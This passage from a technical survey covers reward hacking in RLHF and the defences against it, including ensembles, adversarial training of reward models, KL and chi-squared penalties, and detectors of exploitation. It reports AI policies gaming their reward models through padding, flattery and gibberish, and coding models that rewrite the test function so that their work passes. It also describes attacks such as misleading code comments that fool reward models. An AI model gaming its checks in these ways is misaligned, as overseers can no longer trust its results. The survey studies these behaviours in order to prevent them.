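φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

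Averaging produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually fail, because each may represent the same feature in a different place. Shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned networks similar enough for averaging to work. In the researchers' tests, a weighted average of two networks had an accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Before fine-tuning, they train each head with the backbone frozen, the remedy for feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues tested. To make the networks differ, they vary the data order, the learning rate and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts.

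Averaging weights suppresses features that only a few networks learned. Suppose a feature adds u × v to the score, where u is how strongly the backbone responds to it and v is its weight in the head. One network out of ten has memorised a mislabelled example and has u = v = 1, while the other nine have u = v = 0. Averaging the ten scores leaves a contribution of 0.1, whereas averaging the weights gives u = v = 0.1 and a contribution of 0.01. This fits the paper's finding that weight averaging reduced memorisation of corrupted labels, while score averaging did not.

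In summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more networks, up to ten, raised the policy's peak quality and delayed the later decline, but did not prevent it.

The same arithmetic may explain why. If all ten networks have learned to reward length with u = v = 1, length still contributes 1 after averaging. Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as selecting the predictive mechanisms that stay the same across runs, but a mechanism can be common to every run and still be spurious. WARM also requires shared pretraining, so it can't use the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

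Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. They calculate the smallest change to its parameters that would reverse an update, making a response less likely instead of more likely. They then give less weight in training to responses for which a tiny change is enough.

### Attacking a reward model to repair it

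An ensemble can lower the reward for a suspicious output, but it doesn't correct the reward model that overrated it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) corrects the reward model itself with an algorithm called Adv-RM. The algorithm uses a target reward model R₁, a second reward model R₂, and a policy trained to attack R₁.

1. **Train the attacker.** Let T be the average score that R₁ gives to the starting policy's responses to a prompt. If the attacker's response scores above T, the attacker earns R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise it earns R₁ minus a constant, chosen so that falling below T is always worse.
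2. **Filter the attacks.** Keep a response only if R₁ scores it above T and its value of R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for the starting policy's responses. If those values follow a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of them pass.
3. **Build preference pairs.** Label each attack as the rejected response. For the preferred response, use one from the starting policy that R₁ scores above average.
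4. **Retrain.** Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. **Repeat.** Attack the new reward model, and stop when the attacks no longer work.

No person labels the new pairs. The method relies on the assumption that a response is bad if R₂ scores it very low, which is why λ is large (the researchers tried 8, 10 and 12). Suppose one response scores 4 on R₁ and 0.5 on R₂, and another scores 1 and −2. With λ = 1, the attacker would earn 3.5 for the first and 3 for the second, so it would favour the first, which both models score above average. With λ = 10, it would earn −1 and 21, so it would favour the second, which R₂ scores as poor. In an ablation, giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 92.9% to 16.4%, and removing the threshold T cut it to zero.

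The researchers first tested Adv-RM's attack on a reward model trained with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. An attack counted as a success if the reward model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. A policy given ordinary training against the same reward model, for three times the best number of steps, succeeded on 1.3%.

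They then attacked three leading public reward models. Here, an attack succeeded when the target model rated it above another response but the judge rated it below that response.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

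The human figures are approximate because they come from only 50 samples per method. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacks may also fool the language models used as judges, which could explain the 24%. The weaknesses were crude and differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to text without punctuation.

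After two rounds of adversarial training, the attacks no longer worked. When the researchers used the repaired reward model in reinforcement learning on real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a gold model, the best reward the policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (84.0% compared with 83.3%), another case where a standard accuracy test does not detect a difference that matters under optimisation. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

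Adv-RM can't find errors that R₁ and R₂ share. If both models give a padded answer a score of 4, the attacker earns 4 − 40 = −36 with λ = 10, so training steers it away from padding. This may matter in practice, because the policy that had trained for too long against the reward model mostly wrote good responses with quirks such as too much formatting, which is a different kind of fault from missing punctuation or gibberish. Training on such crude examples still made reinforcement learning more stable, which is encouraging. However, adding many more than 1,000 of them made the policy worse, and the researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another. A different attack might also succeed where this one failed after two rounds.

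The same experiments cast some doubt on penalising disagreement throughout training. R₁ − λR₂ had almost no correlation with the gold score for the starting policy's ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for the attacks (−0.70). A large gap between reward models is therefore good evidence that a response is bad, but a small gap is mostly noise. Coste and colleagues still got good results from a variance penalty, perhaps because squaring the differences gives small disagreements little weight.

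### A reward model chosen to withstand its own policy

The derivation of GRM also sets a reward model against an opposing policy, although its training never uses one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make this contest the definition of a good reward model. Let V_π(R) be the average true reward of a policy π, and V_π(R̂) its average proxy reward. The reward model should solve

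min over R̂ of max over π of |V_π(R) − V_π(R̂)|

This is a minimax problem. Each candidate reward model has a policy whose proxy reward is furthest from its true reward, and the goal is to choose the candidate for which that gap is smallest.

Take again the reward model that is exactly right except on flattery, which makes up one answer in a thousand. If it overrates flattery by 1, it still scores far better on ordinary test data than a second model that is wrong by 0.05 on every answer. But for a policy that always flatters, the gap between the first model's reward and the true reward is 1, so the minimax objective selects the second model.

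A small worst-case gap also guarantees that optimizing the proxy reward loses little true reward, which low average error can't guarantee. If the gap is at most δ for every policy, then the policy with the highest proxy reward earns at most 2δ less true reward than the best policy. This is because the chosen policy's true reward is within δ of its proxy reward, its proxy reward is at least as high as the best policy's, and the best policy's proxy reward is within δ of its true reward. However, the gap depends on the zero point of the scores, which preference pairs don't determine.

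Finding the worst policy sounds intractable, but it resembles an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the policy earns reward for reaching outputs where the reward model is wrong. With human feedback, nobody knows in advance where those outputs are. Dann and colleagues therefore propose a loop:

- train a reward model on all the labels collected so far;
- train a policy to maximise its score;
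- show people the policy's outputs and collect their corrections;
- add the corrections to the data and start again.

Developers already do something close to this when they collect fresh labels in rounds, and the paper argues that this has always been an attempt to solve the minimax objective. The match isn't exact, because a policy trained to maximise the proxy reward will find outputs that the reward model overrates, but training won't push it towards excellent outputs that the reward model underrates. People would therefore never see those outputs or correct their scores.

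The paper's experiments test learned simulators, which a robot's policy can exploit much as it can exploit a reward model. On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, error in those situations more than halved while average error rose by more than a third, a trade-off the objective is designed to make. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it collected new data while the standard simulator learned only from the initial, biased sample. In a second test, both methods collected data for a million steps. Policies trained entirely inside the minimax simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while the standard simulator produced useless policies on three. Dann and colleagues leave language models to future work.

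*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) leaves the proxy reward unchanged and trains the policy to do well under the worst reward function that is still sufficiently correlated with the proxy.

### Does a reward model need to be robust at all?

Collecting labels in rounds is also central to a disagreement about whether robust reward models are necessary. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued in 2023 that machine learning systems are exploitable by default. Researchers first described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013, and nearly a decade of work on defences had not removed the problem. Even Go programs that play far better than any human lose to opponents trained to exploit them. A reward model is especially exposed because training directly rewards the policy for finding the model's errors. FAR AI therefore rated reinforcement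 learning on a learned reward model as high-risk, and imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations and has no score to exploit, as low to medium risk.

Critics reply that the reward model does not need to be this robust. Developers deploy the policy and can discard the reward model, which needs to be accurate only on the outputs that the current policy produces. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the exploit appears in the next batch of outputs that people label, and those labels correct the error. The new reward model will have other errors, but each round allows a little more optimisation before the next correction. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more labels. The critics expect training to need fewer labels over time, because larger models have tended to learn more from each label and a KL penalty slows the policy's change between rounds.

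FAR AI's side accepts much of this but questions how many labels it would take. Suppose a policy can combine 20 independent tricks, such as flattery, padding and false confidence. If the reward model learns from one correction to stop rewarding a trick wherever it occurs, 20 corrections are enough. If it learns only that a particular combination is bad, it could need a correction for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Real cases presumably fall in between. Near the upper end, a reward model would save almost no human effort, and developers might as well train the policy on human judgements directly. Explicit adversarial training has made other systems more robust without making them secure, so it's unclear why the accidental kind between rounds of labelling should do better.

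The number of labels needed could also rise as policies become more capable. Bringing out an ability the language model already has may need little optimisation, but teaching it to do something better than any person in its training data could need far more, and people might not be able to label outputs fast enough. One proposal is to return the policy to its last checkpoint whenever people find an exploit and repeat that stage of training with the corrected reward model. The final policy would then never have earned reward for the exploit, but training would be slower.

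The two sides also disagree about how much an exploit matters. The critics expect a policy that exploits its reward model to be less useful, so companies would have a commercial reason to fix the problem early. The other side worries that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen a tendency towards it, and that later training might teach the policy to hide this tendency instead of removing it.

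The repeated-labelling experiments described earlier partly support each side. Relabelling made the language reward models of Wolf and colleagues more robust, but it didn't fix the robot policies of Tien and colleagues. Neither study used enough labels or large enough models to show how the number of labels needed grows with capability. Adv-RM suggests that a thousand well-chosen examples can generalise to some extent, which favours the critics, but those examples came from an attacker searching for errors, not from the policy's ordinary outputs.

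Repeated correction also depends on labels that can distinguish the exploit from good work. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain a bias, and judges who cared only about quality therefore kept choosing the biased ones. InfoRM, WARM and repeated rounds of labelling all failed to remove the bias without making the answers worse.

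## Can limits on the policy make up for a flawed reward model?

Limits on the policy can keep it away from many outputs that a reward model overrates, even if nobody has found the errors. How well they work depends on what they restrict and how large the errors are. The standard KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes enormous errors on a few outputs. A chi-squared penalty is stricter and has a guarantee, but the guarantee is useful only if the proxy reward correlates well with the true reward on ordinary outputs. Several methods from 2026 are more selective, relying on signs that a particular score or update is unreliable.

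### How a KL penalty treats a rare exploit

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy weights each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), so an output that the reference policy hardly ever produces can dominate only if its score makes up for its rarity. Suppose an exploit has a small reference probability p and scores Δ points more than every other output. It makes up more than half of the optimal policy's outputs once, approximately,

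Δ > β log(1/p)

If p is one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8. An exploit that scores 10 points above everything else then makes up about 2% of outputs when β = 1, but 99.8% when β = 0.5. A developer who doesn't know how much the reward model overrates its worst exploit can't tell which of these outcomes a given β will produce.

### Two early negative results

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, much like stopping training early. At any given divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty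 did, but the researchers could not explain why. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Tien and colleagues had even less success with simulated control tasks. They penalised divergence from the reward model's training data, and estimated the divergence with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart. The policies did even worse than without the penalty at all four strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10. The discriminator stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's. This is weak evidence against the penalty used for language models, because developers can compute that penalty from the probabilities of the two policies without a discriminator.

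Later experiments show that a strong enough KL penalty can prevent a collapse. In the language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. Weak penalties are less effective. When Ono and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with β = 0.01, its gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell.

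None of this contradicts Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty doesn't raise the peak. Choosing β is about as hard as choosing when to stop, because both depend on the true reward. Researchers can use a gold model to find the best β, but developers usually have nothing equivalent.

### When exploitation costs almost no KL divergence

Using a KL penalty assumes that a policy must change a lot to exploit the reward model a lot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this assumption can be false. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X and look at how often very large errors occur under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

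The proof takes all the outputs whose error exceeds some large t and raises their total probability to c/t. This raises the average error by about c or more, because each of these outputs has an error of at least t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table compares a heavy tail, P(X > t) = 1/t³, with a light one, P(X > t) = e^(−t).

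| Outputs made more likely | New total probability | Rise in average error | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 | 1% | At least 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Error above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | At least 10 | 0.0003 | 10 |
| Error above 1,000,000 | 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 0.034 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, yet its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 points. With a heavy tail, this requires a tenth of the KL divergence needed to move a policy from even odds between two answers to 90% and 10%. With the light tail, raising the average error by just 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

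In the heavy-tailed case, the true reward V barely changes if V itself has a light tail, because a KL divergence close to zero can't move V's average far from its value under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy does the task no better than the reference policy.

The light-tailed case can turn out very differently if the error is independent of the true reward. The factor that the KL-penalised optimum applies to each output then splits in two:

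exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Training therefore shifts V and X separately, and the average true reward is the same as if the policy had trained on the true reward with the same β. If V follows a standard normal distribution, that average is 1/β. The error adds to the KL divergence but does not lower the average true reward. The paper states this result for all light tails, but the result requires a tail that falls faster than an exponential. With P(X > t) = e^(−t), the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists.

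Independence matters even more. Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on mediocre outputs, those with V between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have light tails. Yet the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves the average true reward at about 1. (The paper uses this example and gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the mediocre range.)

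To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would take 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, but the results are reasonable evidence that such models can't be exploited with almost no divergence. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain ordinary overoptimisation, which Kwa and colleagues think is more likely to come from dependence between error and true reward.

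Developers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, though this may distort the task. A trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A blog post on the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests a different limit on the policy, which caps how much more likely any action can become. With a cap of 100, the probability of outputs with errors above 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example could rise only from one in a billion to one in ten million, which would add about 0.00015 to the average. Best-of-n already has such a cap, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as before.

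### A penalty with a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and builds its guarantee on this definition. Optimising such a proxy can still produce a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking. In the traffic example, autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway while the cars on the ramps never move.

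The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. Let w be how many times as often the new policy visits a particular state and action as the base policy does. Then

χ² = average of (w − 1) over the new policy's visits

If both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The bound follows from writing the scaled proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Any gain in the proxy is therefore r times the true gain plus the gain in the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can gain at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

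Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² = 9, the bound is about −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen. The paper therefore proposes subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher.

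Limiting chi-squared divergence blocks exploits with low KL divergence because chi-squared grows with w itself, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of w. Between the first two rows of the heavy-tailed example, KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, but χ² rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post from the series behind the paper by Kwa and colleagues, notes that the chi-squared bound works where KL divergence fails. However, the bound requires both rewards to have finite variance, and a developer who never observes the true reward can only guess r.

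The other change is to penalise differences from the base policy in the states a policy visits, as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and still leave the patient with very different glucose levels. A penalty on actions reflects only the small changes in dose, while a penalty on visited states also reflects the change in glucose levels. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

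The researchers estimated divergence in visits with a discriminator, as Tien and colleagues did, but retrained it along with the policy. They tested the penalties in five environments and reported the best setting of each. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
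| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement comes from penalising visits instead of actions, while switching from KL to chi-squared matters most in the tomato game. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared is small compared with the variation between runs. The theory therefore supports replacing the KL penalty in today's chatbots more than this experiment does, and the evidence is stronger for agents.

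### Pessimism as the general principle

These penalties are all pessimistic about unfamiliar outputs. In general, a pessimistic method replaces an output's score r with r − u, where u is the score's margin of error. If a familiar answer scores 2 with a margin of 0.2 and an unfamiliar one scores 5 with a margin of 4, their pessimistic scores are 1.8 and 1, so the familiar answer ranks higher.

If the true reward of every output is within a margin u of its score r, the policy that maximises the average of r − u earns at least as much true reward on average as any other policy π, minus twice π's average margin. The chosen policy's average true reward is at least its average pessimistic score, r − u. That score is at least as high as π's, which is below π's average true reward by at most twice π's average margin. The reward model therefore only needs to be accurate on the outputs of one good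 policy, provided its margin is large enough elsewhere.

A suitable u is hard to find. KL and chi-squared penalties base it on rarity under the reference policy, ensembles on disagreement among their members, and IBL on distance in a compressed representation. Each can assign a small margin to a familiar-looking answer that the reward model badly overrates. But if the margins are too large everywhere, the policy learns very little.

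### Checking the sign of each update

Ono and colleagues argue that pessimism should vary between answers. They show that a correction based on the same worst-case change to the reward model's head for every answer pushes the policy in a single direction and does not distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. They instead examine each answer separately, using a method called Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO).

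Their training algorithm draws a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. The criterion is the smallest change to the head's weights that would flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the reward model's representation of the answer and h̄ is the group's average representation. The update then uses (1 − ε/Δ) · A in place of A.

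Suppose two answers both have A = 1, but one lies at a distance of 2 from the group's average representation (Δ = 0.5) and the other at a distance of 10 (Δ = 0.1). With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6, while the second becomes −1, so training makes the unusual answer less likely. The method therefore works much like a penalty on unusual representations when answers have above-average scores, but it does the opposite when scores are below average. An unusual answer with A = −1 and Δ = 0.1 would get an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce it. In the runs with the smallest policy, the researchers set ε high enough to reverse 40% of the updates in each batch.

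The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each policy's answer beat a human-written one, according to a larger model that served as the true reward.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Best other defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
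| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, and it adds almost no computation to training because the reward model already computes h. Its gains were largest with the smallest policy, and in a separate test with that policy they shrank as the amount of preference data grew. It does not replace the KL penalty, since with β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

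Its criterion measures how sensitive a sign is to the reward model's weights, not whether the sign is correct. If the head puts a large weight on length, a padded answer can have a large A and a large Δ, and the method will treat the update as reliable.

### Splitting the reward after training

The exponential formula also works in reverse. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, then apart from a constant for each prompt, its reward must have been

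r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this to reconstruct a reward from a trained policy. They train a network to score an answer from that policy above several answers from the reference policy. The reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original reward models' scores.

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a sum of a few active features, then splits the score into contributions from individual features. The researchers identify exploitative features using answers already known to be exploits. They flag a feature if it raises the scores of these answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats normally contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 on exploits. That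 is 3 standard deviations above normal, so they flag it. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.0 to 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal and stays in the clean part.

This gives a clean reward, R_clean, and an exploitative one, R_hack. The paper tests four ways of retraining the policy:

- maximise R_clean alone;
- maximise R_clean − η · R_hack, where η sets the strength of the penalty;
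- maximise R_clean while keeping the average of R_hack below a limit;
- sample several answers, keep the one with the highest R_clean − η · R_hack if its R_hack is low enough, and fine-tune on the results.

The first two also use a KL penalty, but they measure it against the policy that needs repair. In an experiment where the true reward was known, the second method raised it from 3.52 to 4.38, the highest result, and reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. Ordinary training with a KL penalty reached a true reward of 3.78 with a gap of 1.42, and InfoRM reached 3.95 with a gap of 1.08. In a separate test, the second method cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

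The comparison favours IR³ because it starts with labelled exploits, which the other methods lack. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it needs about 100 to 500 of them, and they acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds of exploit. The method also finds features that accompany exploits, and some of these features may be harmless. If most of the labelled exploits were about cookery, for example, a feature for recipes could exceed the threshold too.

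### Reading shortcuts from the policy's hidden states

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) look for signs of exploitation inside the policy instead of the reward model. Their experiment has no learned reward model. A language model writes code and earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. It can also rewrite the function that runs the tests, so the exploit is a form of reward tampering.

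They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding and used 60 of them to find a "shortcut" direction. In one pair, the first sentence describes a plan to raise a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. The direction is the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of sentence. Projecting the hidden state for each coding attempt onto this direction gives a shortcut score. This score separated attempts that rewrote the tests from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance.

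During training, the method converts each attempt's shortcut score into z, the number of standard deviations above the average for attempts at the same problem. If z is positive, the reward becomes

r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function. The main experiments use α = 2, which is severe. At z = 1 the factor is about −0.46, so a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. Even an attempt barely above average loses its whole reward.

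| Model | Training | Rewrote the tests | Solved problems honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Could rewrite tests, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Could rewrite tests, shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could rewrite tests, no defence | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Could rewrite tests, shortcut penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |
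| Llama-3.2-3B | Could not rewrite tests | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty worked better than having another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, look for exploits and penalise them, which left exploitation rates of 31.6% and 23.6%. The penalty also did little harm when there was nothing to exploit. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty, almost the same as without it. But denying access to the tests worked best, as Wu and Tang acknowledge. They describe the set-up as a way to study exploitation, not a model of how developers normally configure coding systems.

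It's unclear whether a similar score would detect exploitation of a learned reward model. The sentence pairs describe deliberate attempts to game a measure, which closely matches rewriting a test, but a policy that has gradually learned to write longer answers may have nothing comparable in its hidden states. The penalty also gives a policy an incentive to exploit the tests in ways that produce a low shortcut score. The researchers found that ordinary training, with or without access to the tests, hardly changed the shortcut direction, but they did not report the same check for models trained with the penalty.

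## How well have these defences been tested?

Researchers mainly test defences against reward exploitation in three ways. They can check how often the reward model ranks held-out preference pairs correctly, score the trained policy's outputs with a gold reward model, or have a judge model or people compare those outputs with another policy's. All three can make a defence look better than it is, and which defence scores best often depends on the test.

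### Accuracy after harmless rewrites

Accuracy on preference pairs is the easiest of these to measure, and some reward models exceed 95% on RewardBench. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this accuracy holds after changes that should not affect which answer is better. It applied 28 kinds of rewrite to RewardBench's pairs and tested ten leading reward models. The table gives accuracy before and after five of the rewrites.

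| Rewrite | GRM, 3B | GRM, 8B | Skywork scorer, 8B | Skywork critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra quotation marks | 92% → 92% | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Prompt in a simple letter-shift code | 92% → 66% | 92% → 19% | 91% → 60% | 95% → 80% |
| Swapped formats for mathematical answers | 93% → 80% | 91% → 86% | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 96% → 10% | 96% → 32% | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
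| Jailbreak text around a harmful request | 91% → 89% | 89% → 39% | 91% → 87% | 92% → 89% |

The misleading comments marked each line of the correct program "bad" and each line of the incorrect one "good". They don't change what either program does, but with them added, all four models preferred the incorrect program most of the time. The two GRM models share a training method that keeps a text loss, but their results differ greatly on coded prompts and jailbreaks, so keeping that loss does not by itself make a reward model robust.

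Some of the rewrites, such as typos and machine paraphrases, can change the meaning slightly, so not every lost point is an error. But Wu and colleagues designed the rewrites without any particular model in mind, and they expect targeted attacks to do more damage.

Of the seven models that score each answer separately, the one with the highest original accuracy also lost its lead after 18 of the 28 rewrites. Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. It was less accurate than a standard model on ordinary chat pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on rewritten ones (82.6% against 78.3%). In best-of-64 sampling and in training on the selected answers, it won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have chosen the standard model. However, the new model was worse on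 safety prompts, with or without rewrites. The same Llama model also wrote the paraphrases and judged the comparisons.

High average accuracy can also hide failures on particular exploits. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and an answer that uses one of 13 kinds of exploit. All eight reward models tested failed severely on specific kinds of exploit.

### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

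*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and compares its scores with how the reward models perform when developers use them. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with reward models suited to the policy raised this to about 60, whether the reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Results were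 much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, even if both starting models were fine-tuned versions of the same Llama base model. In those cases, reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO.

Neither experiment is a demanding test of resistance to exploitation. Best-of-16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a collapse later in training would not affect the result.

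*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The paper measures this by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers to the same prompt.

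Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the reward model's scores. For example, if one reward model scores three equally likely answers −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and another scores them −0.005, 0 and 0.005, both rank the answers in the same order. But the second model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the lower bound on its training time is about 22 times as high.

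To test this, researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the starting policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
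| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
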